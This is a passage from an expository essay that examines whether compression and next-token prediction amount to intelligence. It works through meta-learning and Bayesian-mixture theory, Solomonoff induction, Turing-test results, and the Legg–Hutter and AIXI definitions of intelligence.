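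Mahoney had already measured the effect in step 2. One of the seven programs compressed the whole Hardy novel to about 95% of the combined size of its two halves compressed separately, because the first half helped it compress the second. Sutskever's own evidence came from iGPT, a model OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict the next pixel of an image. The better it predicted pixels, the more useful its internal features were for recognising objects. On the standard ImageNet test, it came close to the best methods of the time but did not match them.

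The first four steps hold for the ideal compressor, but a real one can come very close to the ideal on the joint file and still have learned nothing that helps with film reviews. Suppose the best possible code for X and Y together is ten trillion bits, and a real compressor comes within one part in a million of it. Its code is still ten million bits too long, a thousand times more than all 10,000 labels could need. To rule out this failure, one has to assume that the compressor's shortcomings are spread fairly evenly and don't fall on the task of interest.

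Step 5 is an analogy, and Sutskever presented it as one. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post that works through the talk's formulas, says the question of whether gradient descent is good at finding simple programs is complicated. Its main evidence that gradient descent is good at this is that trained networks generalize well. The post denies that this is circular, since anyone who already accepts that simple programs generalize can infer that a network that generalizes well is simple. That inference is fair, but the theory set out to explain good generalization, so it gets little independent support from it. The most notable limitation, according to the post, is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A network has to produce each prediction in a fixed number of steps.

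So the argument gives a good reason why raw text *can* help with a later task, and a limit on how much it can help. It does not show that a particular network will benefit. It also gives no guarantee for tasks that have little in common with the training text, which is where many people would look for general intelligence.

### Language models as the best compressors

Jack Rae, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied the same outlook to large language models in a 2023 talk called "Compression for AGI". He argued that a larger model that learns faster is the better compressor despite its size, because prequential coding never sends the weights. This was his answer to critics, who often treat a big model as a bloated store of its training text. It also answers much of the complaint about the Hutter Prize, provided that the data to be compressed are the trillions of tokens the model learns from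 rather than one gigabyte of Wikipedia.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further and argues that intelligence *is* prediction. Engineers had for years built next-word predictors for modest purposes such as keyboard suggestions. In his account, the surprise came in 2021, when larger versions could hold a conversation and attempt many kinds of tasks. He reasons that if models trained only to predict acquired general ability, then general ability probably consists of prediction. He concedes that the models still have gaps, such as the lack of long-term memory.

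That gap is not a serious problem for the thesis, because predicting the next letter in a ten-year correspondence takes a long memory, and a model without one is not yet a good enough predictor. The thesis is weaker where it infers what a system is from how it was trained. Astral Codex Ten's comparison with evolution suggests that the task that shaped a system does not settle what the system is. Agüera y Arcas's own definition of intelligence also goes beyond prediction to include the ability to influence one's future.

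OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supports this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, with prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning drawing out what is already there. Pachocki tracks progress by log-perplexity, the average log loss on text held back from training. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models.

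Part of that record fits the view poorly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the post, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same score despite being almost three years apart. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki himself lists it as a weakness that step-by-step reasoning raises ability without lowering perplexity. A defender can say that the ability was already latent in GPT-4's base model. But if every later gain counts as latent ability, no result could show that intelligence had grown without better compression, and the claim becomes untestable.

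### What a shorter code leaves out

A compressor saves bits by predicting any text well, whether or not the text is important. Mahoney, making a different point, notes that if there are a thousand ways to word the same idea, recording which one the writer chose takes about 10 bits. Recording whether the sentence contains the word "not" takes at most one bit on average. A model that learns an author's habits of phrasing can therefore save more bits than one that learns whether the author's statements are true. Wikipedia's file is also full of user names, which take many bits to encode but are unimportant.

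The Hutter Prize FAQ answers that noise adds the same amount to every contestant's compressed file, so it cancels out when comparing two compressors. It adds that one can't always tell noise from knowledge. Typing "y" for "z" looks like a random slip, but it may depend on the writer's keyboard, and therefore on the country and the topic. Both points are correct for detail that nobody can predict. They don't cover detail that is predictable and trivial, such as the layout of a table, because a program that learns it gets a better score. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the leading programs are learning grammar, meaning or just formatting, and suspects that the more recent ones fit this file too closely. The rules allow that, since a program doesn't have to work on any other input. Fraser, whose entry ranked second when he submitted it, calls compression of one file a limited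 measure of intelligence.

Testing models on new text would remove part of this problem. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* suggests having models predict edits that people have not yet made to Wikipedia. A model cannot memorise these edits, and to predict them well it must anticipate which facts will go out of date. However, most of the bits could still encode wording rather than facts.

The view also leaves out action. Like McGoldrick's chess program that outputs a grandmaster's probable move, nothing in a pure predictor makes it favour winning over losing. Mahoney's formula for P(a | q) turns a predictor into something that acts by having it give each answer as often as people would. If 60% of people get a question wrong, a machine that follows the formula gets it wrong 60% of the time. To do better, it must select answers by some standard other than how probable they are. Hutter doesn't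 deny this, and his FAQ names two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence, compression and utility maximization (choosing the actions that best serve a goal). His mathematical work combines an ideal predictor with a planner, which the stronger slogan that compression *is* intelligence leaves out. Later definitions of intelligence as success at goals draw on that work.

The defensible part of this view is that good prediction is an ingredient of intelligence. Prediction is extremely useful to anything that pursues goals in an unfamiliar world, and compression is a fair measure of it. But the theorem does not show that either one is equivalent to intelligence.

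### Whether language models approximate the ideal predictor

Much of the case for this view relies on guarantees about the Solomonoff predictor, an ideal predictor that averages over all programs. Researchers disagree about whether language models come anywhere near it.

In 2024 Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock hypothesized that transformers, the networks behind language models, approximate the Solomonoff predictor better than any other existing sequence-prediction method, and they discussed evidence for and against this. In 2025 Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei made the stronger claim that training approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs, because lowering the loss amounts to shortening a program that outputs the data. They argued that next-token prediction then approximates the ideal prediction. Hector Zenil argued the opposite in 2026, saying that language models compress statistically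 by exploiting how often things occur together and do not look for the programs that generated the data.

The decimal digits of π illustrate the distinction. Each digit appears about equally often in any long stretch, so a purely statistical compressor needs about 3.3 bits per digit, as it would for random digits. But a program of a few hundred bytes can compute as many digits of π as desired. The Solomonoff predictor would therefore predict the digits of π far better than random ones, while a predictor that only counts digit frequencies would do equally badly on both.

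The two sides partly mean different things by "approximate". The combined length of a trained model and the code for a text is an upper limit on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, and better training lowers that limit. Gzip also gives an upper limit, and neither limit has been shown to be close to the real value. Zenil is right that language models fall far short of the ideal on data such as the output of a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed, but no practical method could get close on such data.

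However, "statistical" is too narrow a word for what a network can learn. Training can lead a small network to weights that add pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data, which a table of frequencies cannot do, because a procedure for addition gives a lower loss than a table. Finding out how often this happens with ordinary text requires studying trained networks, since it can't be derived from Solomonoff's theorem or a proof about upper limits.

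## The view that next-token training produces a general learner

One can doubt that compression is intelligence and still think that next-token training produces an intelligent system. The main argument for this comes from research on meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. On this view, the most important thing a language model gets from its training text is a general way of learning, which it applies to whatever is in the prompt.

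### Two loops of learning

Meta-learning involves two nested loops. In the outer loop, a training program adjusts the network's weights slightly after each batch of tasks. In the inner loop, the network works through a single task with its weights fixed, and only its internal state (the numbers it computes from what it has seen so far) changes.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a maze. An agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent trained in many different mazes learns a strategy for exploring. When the second agent explores a new maze, its weights don't change. It holds what it finds out about the maze in its internal state, and loses it when that state resets. The outer loop, which is training across many mazes, is slow and needs a lot of data, but it allows the inner loop, which is learning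 within a new maze, to work with very little.

For a language model, the outer loop is the training run, and the inner loop is any learning that happens as the model reads one document or prompt. Nobody designs the inner loop, so if it exists, it arose in training because it lowers the log loss.

### Why the best predictor has to infer the task

Ortega's group, at DeepMind, worked out what the inner loop has to compute. Suppose that every training sequence comes about in two steps. First, chance picks a task t, with probability w(t). Then the task produces a sequence x, with probability P(x | t). The network sees x but never t. Over the whole of training, the sequence x therefore turns up with probability

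M(x) = the sum, over all tasks t, of w(t) × P(x | t).

This is the Bayesian mixture of the tasks. The central result is that M is also the predictor with the lowest expected log loss. To prove it, take any other predictor Q. Its expected loss is higher than M's by

the sum, over all sequences x, of M(x) × log₂(M(x) / Q(x)).

For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only when z is 1. Setting z = Q(x)/M(x) shows that the sum above is at least the sum of M(x) − Q(x), divided by ln 2. This lower bound is zero because the probabilities in M and Q each add up to one. So every predictor other than M does worse than M.

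A mixture sounds like a fixed average, but it adapts as a sequence comes in. Dividing the probability of "x followed by a" by the probability of x gives M's prediction for the next symbol a:

M(a | x) = the sum, over all tasks t, of w(t | x) × P(a | x, t).

Here w(t | x) is the weight of task t after seeing x. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to w(t) × P(x | t), so tasks that made x more likely gain weight. The best predictor therefore behaves as if it were working out which task it faces and predicting accordingly. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model without memory of earlier symbols cannot in general do this, however powerful it is otherwise.

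The formula for M has the same form as the Solomonoff predictor's, with tasks in place of programs, and the same algebra gives a similar guarantee. On a sequence from task t, M's total log loss is at most log₂(1/w(t)) bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start. For a task that supplies one in a million training sequences, this bound is about 20 bits, however long the sequence is.

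The result is easy to check with coin flips. Suppose each training sequence comes from a different coin, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A predictor without memory does best by always outputting 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit per flip. A predictor given each coin's bias would average about 0.72 bits. A predictor can remove part of that 0.28-bit difference only by estimating the bias from earlier flips, so training favours one that does.

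Now suppose that a new coin has come up heads 7 times in 10 flips. A coin that lands heads with probability b produces that particular sequence with probability b⁷(1 − b)³, so Bayes' rule weights each bias by this amount. The probability of heads on the next flip is the average of b under these weights:

∫ b⁸(1 − b)³ db ÷ ∫ b⁷(1 − b)³ db = 8/12.

The general rule is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). It gives 1/2 before the first flip, and 71/102, or about 0.70, after 70 heads in 100. The answer after ten flips is a little below 0.7 because ten flips are weak evidence and the average coin in training came up heads half the time.

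A trained network can follow this rule with its weights fixed, because the weights implement the rule and the internal state only has to track two counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten flips each. When they plotted its internal states, the points formed a grid very similar to the one theory predicts. Each point in the predicted grid stands for a number of heads and a number of tails, regardless of their order.

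Genewein's group made the problem harder by swapping the coin for another at unannounced moments. The best predictor then has to weigh all the times a swap might have happened, and the known algorithms for doing this exactly are quite elaborate. After training on log loss alone, several kinds of network, including transformers, nearly matched those algorithms on sequences of 256 flips. The networks also came to rely on the pattern of swaps in their training data. They did less well on a different pattern, just as the exact algorithm for the training pattern did.

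The proof is about the best possible predictor, so it applies to a real network only if some setting of the weights reproduces M and training finds that setting. These small networks come close to meeting both conditions. Ortega's group calls the second a very strong assumption in general.

### From coins to documents

In text, each document is roughly a task. Its language, subject, author and format stay mostly the same throughout, like a coin's bias across flips, so a predictor that infers them early will predict the rest better. No one has to label the tasks, because the loss depends only on the text.

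In 2020, Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from its prompt as meta-learning. Later that year, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, but was otherwise much the same kind of system. While GPT-2 had learned some common tasks, such as summarizing, GPT-3 could follow directions and learn new tasks from a few examples. Gwern concluded that GPT-3 had "learned to learn" simply because its training text was varied enough.

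Gwern's explanation is that a large network contains many competing sub-models. Those that memorize sums predict best early in training, but the internet contains far too many sums to memorize, so a sub-model that adds eventually replaces them. Gwern applies the same reasoning to learning procedures. If the text contains many procedures that differ slightly from one document to the next, a general method for learning them predicts better than a separate sub-model for each. On this account, GPT-2 was too small, or trained too briefly, to develop such a method. Gwern offers this as a suggestion and does not identify any such sub-models inside GPT-3.

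The essay also sets out what it calls the pretraining thesis, an argument that this process has no obvious stopping point. A model that has learned nothing about text needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it down to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and from then on the gains are tiny. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that can't match pronouns to names must guess between "he" and "she", which adds 1 bit to its loss. Spread over 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or of what happens to ice cream in a freezer, reduces the loss even less on average. But once the easier improvements have been made, only these remain, so a model whose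 loss continues to fall must be learning such things.

Gwern had long found this argument hard to refute but unconvincing, because it "feels too much like a magic trick". The argument shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that any real model would reach that loss. There might not be enough text in the world, or a model might keep absorbing facts and turns of phrase without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's performance changed Gwern's mind about whether the approach works in practice. Gwern did not know what a further fall in loss would bring, and wrote that nobody else seemed to know either.

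Sang Michael Xie and colleagues formalized the idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022). They assume that each training document has a single hidden concept. They treat the text as the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and produces a word at each one. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. A predictor of such documents has to infer the concept from the words so far. Given a prompt containing several examples of one task, it infers the concept they share and continues accordingly. Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting predictions are close to the best possible.

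The earlier prompt "bread: pain, milk: lait, cheese:" shows how quickly such an inference can work. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is an English–French glossary, and that "pain" follows "bread:" half the time in a glossary but only once in 100,000 times in other documents. Seeing "pain" then multiplies the odds that the document is a glossary by 50,000, from about 1:10,000 to 5:1. If the same figures hold for "lait" after "milk:", the odds rise to 250,000:1. Two examples are enough because the model already learned French in training and only has to work out that it is relevant here.

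Genewein and colleagues point out that Xie's account relies on special characters that separate the examples, and on evidence strong enough to single out one concept. The mixture result requires neither, and it explains why training on log loss produces this kind of inference.

A more basic difficulty is applying the theorem to text rather than coins. M(x) is simply the true probability of each sequence in the training data. An experimenter who trains a network on coins knows what the tasks are, but text has no official division into tasks, and one could divide the same collection in many ways or treat it as a single task. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review of this line of work by several of its main contributors, concedes that defining a task for internet text remains elusive. It also notes that tests of large language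 models have found systematic departures from Bayesian inference, which it attributes to the gap between the ideal predictor and a network of limited size.

So for text, the theorem alone shows only that the best predictor reproduces the statistics of the text, including how later parts depend on earlier ones. This is still a substantial claim, because documents differ from each other in lasting ways and a predictor does better by adapting to each one, whatever one calls the things it adapts to.

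### Training on random programs

If the training mixture determines what kind of learner comes out, the most general learner would come from training on the output of random programs, according to *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024). When random bits serve as the program for a general-purpose computer, a given program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), which is also its weight in the Solomonoff predictor. A network that predicted the outputs of such programs perfectly would therefore be the Solomonoff predictor.

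The ideal version of this training set is impossible to produce because some programs run forever and others print without end. The programs were in a tiny language with seven instructions, such as "add one to this cell" and "print this cell", and could print 17 different symbols. The experimenters gave each program 200 memory cells and stopped it after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They proved that the mixture approaches the ideal one as such limits rise.

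Most random programs print nothing of interest. Making some instruction sequences more probable than others raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. The group also proved that the mixture remains universal after such a change, provided, roughly, that every finite program still has some chance of being drawn.

They trained five kinds of network on this data. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory: a plain one, one with a stack attached, one with a tape attached, and an LSTM, which has a better-protected memory. The fifth was a transformer. Each came in three sizes and trained on about 64 million sequences. For comparison, they also trained the same kinds of network on a family of random binary sources, in which each bit depends on a varying number of the bits before it, and on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing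 a string.

The best predictor for the binary sources is known, and the largest transformer matched it so closely that their predictions overlap on a graph. The largest transformer also did best on the 15 tasks. On the random programs, larger networks generally had a lower loss, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

Since no one can compute the Solomonoff predictor's score, the group estimated an upper limit on the ideal log loss. They took the program that had produced each sequence, removed its redundant instructions, and calculated the limit from the probability of drawing the shortened program. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, without access to the programs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the limit is based on one program, while the Solomonoff predictor adds up the weights of all the programs that can print the same sequence. The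 limit can therefore be far too high, and the group itself calls it rather loose.

In the most direct test of general learning, networks trained on random programs had to predict sequences from the other two sources. On the 15 algorithmic tasks, the transformers were only slightly more accurate than an untrained guesser. On the binary sources, the LSTMs benefited most. This is evidence that a network can learn patterns from random programs that help it predict other kinds of sequences, but these networks were far from being able to solve arbitrary tasks.

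Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the in-context abilities of large language models may be a sign of a rough approximation to the Solomonoff predictor. They add that human text has an advantage over random programs because it is full of tasks that people want done. In a 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues treat web-scale training as training on a heavily biased but approximately universal mixture, and call this arguably the strongest justification for how companies train language models. However, the theorem requires every program to keep some probability, and they accept that even vast collections of human text don't cover the outputs of all programs. The theorem therefore does not apply to web text, and their case depends on web text being varied enough to come close to meeting that requirement.

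### What remains when the network is only nearly ideal

No real network reaches the lowest possible loss, and until recently the theory did not establish how much this matters. Li and Teng (2026) give a bound in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If a network's expected log loss, summed over a whole sequence, is η bits above the ideal, then its additional prediction error is at most about 0.7η, averaged over tasks in the proportions of the training mixture. They measure error by summing the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each symbol. A network whose overall loss is close to ideal therefore predicts almost as well as the ideal on a typical task.

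The guarantee for any one task is much weaker. If a task has weight w in the mixture, the additional error on it can be on the order of η/w, and Li and Teng prove that no better general bound is possible.

To illustrate their construction, suppose a task always produces the same very long string of 0s and 1s, and only one training sequence in a million begins the way this string does. The ideal predictor is altered so that, once a sequence has begun this way, it outputs 1/2 for each of the next million symbols, for as long as the sequence keeps following the string. Each altered prediction adds at most 1 bit of loss and is used in at most one sequence in a million, so the expected loss rises by at most 1 bit in total, which would be practically invisible in training. Yet on this task the altered predictor guesses at random a million times in a row, for a total squared error of 500,000. If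 the task has a weight of about one in a million, the ideal predictor's total error on it is at most about 14.

The theorem formalizes a gap in Sutskever's compression argument, which depends on a compressor's shortcomings being spread fairly evenly over tasks. Li and Teng see it as an explanation for why models can have excellent average scores and still fail badly in rare situations. The theorem shows that the two are compatible, but it describes the worst network that a given loss allows, and ordinary training may produce networks whose errors are spread much more evenly.

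Li and Teng propose to remedy this by changing the mixture of training data. If a share λ of the data comes from some family of tasks, the penalty for that family is of the order of η/λ, however rare those tasks are in ordinary text. For the same η, raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred makes the penalty 10,000 times smaller. They present this as a reason to add synthetic data and to fine-tune on important tasks that are underrepresented in the original text. Their reasoning seems sound and fits what companies do. But the remedy works only for tasks that someone has thought of in advance, and a general learner is appealing because it should cope with other tasks too.

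### How learning from context is a kind of compression

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* connects the meta-learning view with the compression view. Prequential coding compresses data with a model that keeps learning from that data. The earlier examples applied it to a whole training run, in which the weights change, but the paper applies it to a single sequence, with the weights fixed. At each position, the network's internal state acts as a model fitted to the sequence so far, so the sum of the log losses is the prequential code length of the sequence, with the network as the learning program.

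Training on next-token prediction therefore adjusts a model's weights to make this code short on average over many sequences. A short code requires good predictions after very few examples. A learner that fits an elaborate rule to the accidental details of its first examples will predict the next one badly, which makes the code longer. The paper concludes that next-token training favours learners that infer simple models from the context, a preference known as Occam's razor.

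To test this, the researchers trained two versions of the same transformer on small, artificial problems such as fitting a line or a wave to noisy points. One version had to predict the value at a new point, as in next-token prediction, and the other had to predict the value at a point it had already seen. Both had to compress the context into a short summary so that neither could look up the answer. With few points in the context, the first version predicted new points better on every problem, and the gap was larger on the harder problems. With many points, the two did equally well. When the researchers plotted the curves the networks inferred from 15 points, the second version's bent to follow the noise, while the first version's were simpler and closer to the true curves.

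They also compared learning from context with the usual method, in which a fresh network adjusts its weights to fit the points. The fresh network did worse with few points and about as well with many, except on the hardest problem, where it overtook the in-context learner once it had enough data. One likely reason is that a transformer has to learn from its context in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, whereas ordinary training can continue for as long as necessary.

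Next-token training can produce a preference for simple explanations, but which explanations count as simple depends on the training mixture. Ortega and colleagues ask which number comes next in the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 fits all four numbers and gives 29 as the next. People say 5 and consider it the simpler answer. Singling out a task with weight w in the mixture takes log₂(1/w) bits, so a simple explanation is one that was common in training. A network trained mostly on sequences from formulas like that one would likely answer 29.

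### Which tasks the guarantee covers

The bound of log₂(1/w) bits is infinite when w, the task's weight in the training mixture, is zero. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for such a task, even with a perfect network.

A network can still handle some new tasks. One trained on coins of every bias can predict a coin whose exact bias never came up in training, because the mixture covers the whole range. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, it will keep predicting about 1/2 forever, because no coin in its mixture reliably alternates and the two counts it keeps don't record order.

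Grau-Moya's experiments show how unpredictable a network's behaviour becomes outside the mixture. On the binary sources, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM were close to ideal on sequences of 256 symbols, the length they had trained on. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTM got only somewhat worse while the transformer failed badly, although the exact algorithm for these sources works at any length. The theory does not distinguish the two networks, because both had learned nearly the same predictor for sequences in the mixture. The 2026 review attributes the difference to their design, and probably to the way transformers represent positions in a sequence.

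Prompting has the same limit. In Genewein and colleagues' account, a prompt steers a predictor by supplying evidence. For example, a made-up record of 70 heads and 30 tails prepares a coin predictor for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A prompt can single out any task that has some weight and differs from the others, but not a task with no weight. Prompts also can't prepare the predictor for some combinations of familiar tasks. No record of flips can prepare it for a coin that is equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, because more flips always concentrate its weight around a single bias.

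*In-context learning and Occam's razor* tests GPT-4 on the game Mastermind, a task that was probably rare in its training text. A player tries to find a hidden code, here eight digits from 1 to 6, and learns after each guess how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the code but in the wrong place. GPT-4 received a description of the task and a series of guesses with their scores, and had to predict the score of a new guess. It did much worse than a small transformer trained on Mastermind, and even worse than a baseline that ignored the guess and used only how often each score had occurred so far. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the test used the probabilities it gave directly, without step-by-step reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But it shows that training on very broad text did not make GPT-4 a good learner on every simple task.

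Large transformers nevertheless do well on a wide range of material. The review suggests that their training text may be so broad that most tasks that seem new fall within the mixture of tasks it covers. This is difficult to check in advance for any particular task, because nobody can list the tasks in a web-sized collection of text or say how much weight each one has.

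## What earlier definitions of intelligence say about next-token training

The arguments from compression and meta-learning go from the training task to the kind of system it should produce. Most definitions of intelligence, apart from those that equate it with prediction, instead describe what an intelligent system can do and leave open how it became able to do it. Under each of these definitions, the training task, the base model and the post-trained agent can therefore differ in whether they count as intelligent.

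### Passing for human

Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, which Mahoney wanted to replace with a compression test, is not strictly a definition of intelligence. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Turing asks whether machines can think, and uses the word "intelligence" only once after the paper's title. But many people have treated passing the game as a sign of intelligence, and a language model passed it in 2025.

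In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa got those scores with a prompt that told them to play a particular kind of person. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by showing knowledge, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. In an earlier contest, a judge made the reverse error and took a person for a machine because the person knew too much about Shakespeare.

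Of all the standards in this section, Turing's suits next-token prediction best, since the training task rewards a model for continuing text as people would. Post-training may even make the imitation game harder, because it gives a model like GPT-4.5 an assistant's manner, which is easy to recognise. That could be why GPT-4.5 needed a prompt to write like an ordinary person. The game doesn't test the training task itself, because only a system that answers can take part. The old objection that a giant look-up table could pass applies to any test based on behaviour alone.

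### Manipulating symbols

In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed that a physical system is capable of general intelligent action if and only if it can store and manipulate symbols, meaning patterns that can stand for things and combine into larger structures. They counted behaviour as intelligent if it suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

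A language model reads and writes symbols, but between input and output it computes with long lists of numbers that nobody designed to stand for anything. Whether it manipulates symbols in Newell and Simon's sense therefore depends on whether one considers its text, its internal computation or the computer running it. The computer certainly does, but so does every general-purpose computer, even one running a spreadsheet, so this requirement rules out very little. Their other requirement, that behaviour serve the system's ends, is more restrictive. A base model has no obvious ends, while an agent that writes and runs programs to fix a bug meets the requirement much better.

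### Achieving goals in many environments

The most precise definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). The paper reviewed dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and found three recurring features: the individual interacts with an environment, succeeds or fails at some goal, and has to cope with situations it could not have fully anticipated. It summed these up as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

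They then turned the sentence into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after everything that has happened so far.
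- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, also after everything that has happened so far, including the agent's actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. It stands for success, and the environment defines the goal by what it rewards.
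- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts about a million times as much as one of 30.

Because of these weights, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low. It gets nearly full reward in one rather complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation. This learner can't play chess, but it does a little better than chance in a huge number of simple environments, so its total score is higher.

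Their Two Coins Game shows why a predictor has no score by itself. A player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, a perfect predictor gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to zero, one and two heads, but these win nothing until a rule turns them into a guess. A rule that always guesses the most probable number wins half the rounds. A rule that draws the guess at random in proportion to the probabilities, as text generators normally do, wins only 3/8 (1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16). A rule that always guesses zero heads wins a quarter. The predictor is the same in all three cases, so the score belongs to the combination of predictor and rule.

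Choosing the most probable outcome is not always enough either. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide or climb it. Resting gives a reward of 1/32 in the first turn and 1/64 in the second. Climbing gives no reward in the first turn, but sliding down gives 1/4 in the second. An agent that considers only the next turn's reward will rest forever, even if it predicts that reward perfectly, so it has to compare sequences of actions to do better.

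A predictor with a sensible guessing rule would excel in every environment that simply rewards good guesses about what comes next, and there are infinitely many of these. But in all of them, the agent's output has no effect on what comes next. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter showed that sequence prediction and classification are passive problems of this kind, and that games and other active problems do not reduce to them. Legg and Hutter criticize the C-Test, an intelligence test made of letter sequences such as "a, d, g, j" (the answer is m), for the same reason, writing that succeeding in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

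### Hutter's ideal agent

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described several years earlier, gets the highest possible score on this scale. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it by combining two existing theories. Solomonoff's theory covers how to predict data from an unknown source, but not how to act. Sequential decision theory covers how to choose actions when the environment is known. AIXI uses the Solomonoff predictor to supply the knowledge of the environment that decision theory requires. In each turn, it does the following:

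1. It gives every program that could be the environment a weight, which depends on the program's length and on how well it fits what has happened so far.
2. For every possible sequence of its own future actions, it uses the weighted programs to predict which observations and rewards would follow. The later actions in a sequence may depend on what it observes along the way.
3. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward, sees what happens, and starts again.

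The first step is the Solomonoff predictor with one change. The original predicts the next symbol from earlier symbols, while AIXI's version predicts what would follow *if* the agent took a certain action. The difference matters for systems that learn from text. Fire brigades send more engines to big fires, so in their records, fires that got ten engines usually did more damage than fires that got two. A predictor trained on these records should therefore predict heavy damage after a report that ten engines set out. But someone deciding how many to send needs to know what ten engines would do to this particular fire, and the most probable continuation of the record can be misleading about that.

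In one respect, nearly all of AIXI's intelligence comes from prediction. Hutter shows that once the environment is known, choosing the best actions is in principle only a matter of calculation, so everything AIXI has to learn is in the predictor. This gives some support to the view that compression is the hard part of intelligence. But AIXI has unlimited computing power. For any real system, searching through plans is itself extremely difficult, as it is in chess, where the rules are completely known but nobody can calculate perfect play.

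AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason the Solomonoff predictor is. Hutter also described a version restricted to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per turn. But its computing time grows in proportion to t × 2^l, and 2^l has 302 digits when l is only 1,000.

The measure of intelligence has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from a quantity that one can only approach in the limit is not straightforward. How two agents rank can also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a definition based on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight.

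Legg and Hutter's definition scores agents, so the next-token training task itself has no score. A base model has one only after somebody decides which of its outputs count as actions and what the rewards are, and the score depends partly on those decisions. A post-trained agent that browses, runs programs and checks results interacts with an environment, so it has a definite score, although nobody can calculate it. Legg and Hutter used rewards to convey the goal because they thought that understanding instructions in words was too much to demand of an agent in general. Current agents, however, usually get their goal in words and receive no reward while they work, so testing one on this definition would mean telling it what the rewards are.

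### Adapting and learning with little

Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. The computer scientist Pei Wang disagrees. He defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system makes the best use of what it has, even if it fails. A system that had the complete answer stored would have nothing to adapt to. In a survey of specialists published in 2018, 56% agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the highest figure for any of the nine definitions in the survey.

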